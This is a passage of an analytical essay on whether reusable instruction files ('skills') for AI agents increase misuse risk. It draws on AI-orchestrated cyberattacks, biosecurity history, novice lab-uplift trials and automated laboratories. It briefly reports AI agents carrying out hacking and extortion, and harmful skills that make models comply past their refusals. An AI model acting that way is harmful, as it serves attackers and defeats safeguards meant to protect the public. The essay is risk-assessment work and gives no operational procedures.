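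Complete software packages for breaking into computers seem to have spread more than skills for doing so. Anthropic found several attackers using publicly available programs that coordinate AI agents in much the same way as the espionage group's private software. None of the cyber operations in the report depended on a technique new to defenders. The difference was that agents did work that used to require a team. The security company Recorded Future (2026) similarly found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of the year added AI to existing methods and were not fully autonomous.

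### Would a manual have done as much?

Neither the registries nor the attacks show that anyone did more harm with a skill than they could have done by giving the same agent the same text as a plain document. HarmfulSkillBench did not test plain documents, the extortionist used what amounts to one, and the companies that investigated the 2026 cases could not rerun them with different files.

There is better evidence that these skills are easy to reuse. A person can find thousands of skills for prohibited uses, install one with a single command and, without reading it, have an agent act on it. For common kinds of fraud or hacking, this probably saves an unskilled person some effort. It is harder to show that it saves effort for someone who already has a capable agent, because that agent could find or write similar instructions itself if it didn't refuse.

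A harmful skill might matter most when a model would otherwise refuse, since the skills in HarmfulSkillBench seemed to work mainly by making models more likely to comply. An open-weight model modified to comply with everything would already do so without the skill, so the skill would have to give the user better information or a working script.

The lack of a known attack using a shared harmful skill is only weak reassurance. Anthropic and Google mostly see what people do with the companies' own models, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable or new. If someone downloaded a fraud skill and ran it with an open-weight model on their own computer, neither company would have an account to ban or a record to study. An investigator might find the skill later on a seized computer. Finding the same file in attacks by unconnected people who could not have managed without it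 would be much stronger evidence than anything published so far.

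## Laboratory protocols and knowledge that text does not carry

An AI agent that reads instructions for attacking a computer network can also carry them out. In laboratory biology, a person usually has to handle the materials, and written steps, called protocols, have often not been enough on their own. Biologists were arguing about whether to publish dangerous protocols long before anyone wrote instructions for AI agents.

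### The bird flu papers

By 2011 two teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread readily among ferrets, which scientists consider a good model for how flu spreads between people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity wanted details left out of the two studies before they were published, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) recounts.

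Fouchier's general result had been public since September. In Bostrom's terms, the board was trying to contain a data hazard after the idea hazard had spread.

Both authors agreed to submit redacted papers. According to CIDRAP's *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, this meant they were no longer sharing their data in full, so American and Dutch export controls took effect. The controls also restricted the board's own review. WGBH (2012) reported that foreign experts could read the new versions only after both governments had issued special licences, and only on paper copies that they had to return.

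On 30 March 2012, after hearing from the researchers again, the board reversed itself and recommended publishing both papers in full. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said a major factor was that it was impossible to find a way to share the full studies only with selected people.

The Dutch government took longer to allow publication. Its health minister had told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Fouchier believed the work was basic research and therefore exempt, and at one point planned to submit the paper without a permit. The government granted the permit on 27 April, as CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports, and *Science* published the paper in June.

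Fouchier had accepted the licence under protest. A district court later upheld the licence requirement and Erasmus appealed, according to The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*. In July 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) asks whether the annulment supported the government or returned the debate to the beginning.

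This case gives some support to sceptics who doubt that skills are more than ordinary information hazards, since a government needed no theory about format to treat a scientific manuscript as something it could license. But the board had hoped to give the details only to people who needed them, and it gave up because nobody knew how. A skill registry that restricted a dangerous procedure to vetted users would have the same problem as soon as one of them made a copy.

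### Why a protocol can fail in the next laboratory

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, has long argued that access to technical details, which the H5N1 dispute was about, is the smaller part of the problem. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examines past weapons programmes, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Gathering the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success in any of them. Success also depended heavily on how people organised and managed the work, and secrecy hindered programmes by keeping knowledge from spreading within them.

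Written instructions do not convey tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, gives the clearest example. Soviet scientists developed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and sent it to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production. The plant received extensive protocols and samples of the agent, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, staff and local conditions then took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original design.

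This was, in effect, an exported procedure. The recipients had the full text, the material and state backing, but they still needed help from the people who wrote the procedure.

A better protocol could presumably have included some of what the authors knew, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of it could not have been written down. People may not be aware of the small habits that make their experiments work, so they can't describe them, and a colleague picks up these habits only by working alongside them for a long time. A team also knows things that none of its members knows alone, and this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

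According to the same account, AI does not change this much. A novice can't tell whether a model's advice is wrong, and even perfect advice is still text, which can't carry all the knowledge the work requires. Turning a dangerous microbe into a weapon also takes several further stages, each requiring different skills.

The evidence has limits. The Soviet plant was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, and a small group might settle for much less. All of these programmes also predate language models, so none of them could use one to examine a failed experiment and suggest what to try next.

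### How much practice is enough?

The usual objection is that technology keeps replacing skill. Laboratories now buy kits for work researchers once did from scratch, order DNA from suppliers and send samples out for analysis. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have predicted "de-skilling" from each new technology since the 1980s, and that earlier programmes rarely failed because they lacked access to technology.

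Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make a different objection. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. They think that people use the term tacit knowledge for skills that differ enormously in difficulty:

| Skill | Time to acquire, by their estimate |
|---|---|
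| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Many people have the skills at the top of the table. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some teenagers grow gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it.

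The two sides disagree more about what a malicious person would attempt than about laboratory work. The difficulty at Stepnogorsk was mostly in adapting a protocol to a new site, a skill near the bottom of the table. If a dangerous procedure needs only the skills near the top, a patient beginner with good instructions might manage it. The estimates rest on judgement, though, and the obvious way to check them is to test beginners in a laboratory.

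### Help with questions and help at the bench

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this in the summer of 2025. As Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters turned off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

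Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them a protocol. They had a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

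Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting far more people to succeed than did, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results were more favorable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for significance), and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. More of that group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

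The results look different when novices only have to write. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on biology questions and coding exercises done entirely on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which non-experts wrote a protocol for recreating a virus and the institute judged whether the protocol was feasible.

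| What novices had to do | Internet only | With models | Effect of models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions and write code | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct | Odds × 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Write a feasible protocol | – | – | Odds × 4.7 (2.8–7.9) |
| Complete the core bench tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Rate × 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Succeed at a typical bench task (pooled estimate) | – | – | Rate × 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

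Odds ratios run higher than ratios of rates, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but that can't explain a difference this large. Models clearly help beginners produce better text about biology, but their help at the bench was modest at most and might have been nothing.

One of the models available in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). Yet both groups of novices named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may be better than text at conveying things like how healthy cells look, which is roughly what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted.

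### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the records, by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, that complicates that reading. The reanalysis focused on a task in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method, a choice that requires no manual skill.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which seemed to reflect a lack of practical skill. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were following a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%.

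Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This matters a lot for skills, because a file can hold a correct choice of materials. If the other 31 people had started with a workable plan and done as well as the 29, about 25 people in total would have succeeded, roughly twice as many as did. That is a generous estimate, since the people who found a workable plan were probably more able than the rest. A printed page with the right answer would have helped the 31 just as much as a skill. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed.

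Later evidence is limited. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Reflection's new model or a rival, Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is somewhat too firm, because Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. The participants only wrote plans, so the trial could not measure laboratory skill or show whether the plans would work. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

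Less reassuringly, the UK AI Security Institute's internal studies have found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute said in its report that it aimed to release more of these results. Without sample sizes or a comparison group, it is hard to know how far the findings contradict Active Site's trial.

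None of these researchers gave novices a tested skill. The participants had to get their procedures by asking questions, so the trials show what a conversation with a model adds to internet access, but give less evidence about what a finished procedure would add.

### Laboratories that agents can operate

All of this assumes that a person does the work. That might not be true in an automated laboratory, where an agent could read a procedure and have robots carry it out.

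OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. OpenAI says that over six rounds, the model designed a batch of experiments, the laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Che, Thavarajah and colleagues report that the system cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the previous best method and raised the yield by 27%. The project took two months and more than 36,000 tests, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

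A robotic laboratory can evidently run enough trials for a model to learn from them, and somebody could turn the records into a skill. But the skill would describe what worked with that laboratory's machines and materials, and a procedure that works in one place can fail in another, as happened at Stepnogorsk. Laboratories with identical robots should differ less from each other than two Soviet factories did.

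AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, can do a wider range of work. A user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and a group of agents finds the literature, designs the procedure, writes the code and operates the instruments. According to the journalist 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, each instrument has a plain-language description of what it can do and a standard code interface. This is very close to how a skill works. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back correctly in 11,382 equipment operations.

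Every experiment still relied on human expertise, although the person requesting the experiment didn't have to supply any. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. Turner adds that the study does not establish that a novice could use the system for dangerous work.

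Automated laboratories elsewhere have similar needs, and the title of Sisson's (2026) article, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that graduate students meet them. Some failures are also hard to notice. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists contamination, sample mix-ups, silent failures and protocols whose intent is ambiguous. A contaminated sample may produce no error message for a script to count, so the repeated checking that makes the spreadsheet skill useful is much harder to reproduce in biology.

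### Checking the experiment instead of the file

AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before the instruments move. This can catch a mistake such as measuring a sample before it is loaded, but it isn't designed to check whether the experiment should be run at all. In a commentary quoted by Turner, James Zou also distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity, and calls for laboratories to screen proposed experiments. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, said that the laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, with steps that a human must authorise and a way to pause work in progress. Turner would add controls on who can use such a laboratory and records of who approved what.

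DNA suppliers offer a partial model for screening at automated laboratories, since many of them check both the customer and the sequence ordered. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a programme on this subject at NIST, the American standards agency. A supplier's check covers only what people order, so an automated laboratory would also need to screen the whole experiment.

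Such checks could work where the H5N1 board could not, because the owner of a laboratory doesn't need to control the file. Anyone who wants to use it there has to ask the owner. This protection is only as good as the least careful owner, and it weakens if the equipment becomes cheap enough for people to run at home.

An agent can perform every step of a spreadsheet repair, and one with a strong enough model can perform every step of some attacks on software. In biology, for now, an agent can perform only the steps that existing machines can carry out, in a laboratory that trained staff keep running. A skill removes the need for an experienced reader only where the agent can perform the steps, and a person still has to learn how to do the rest.
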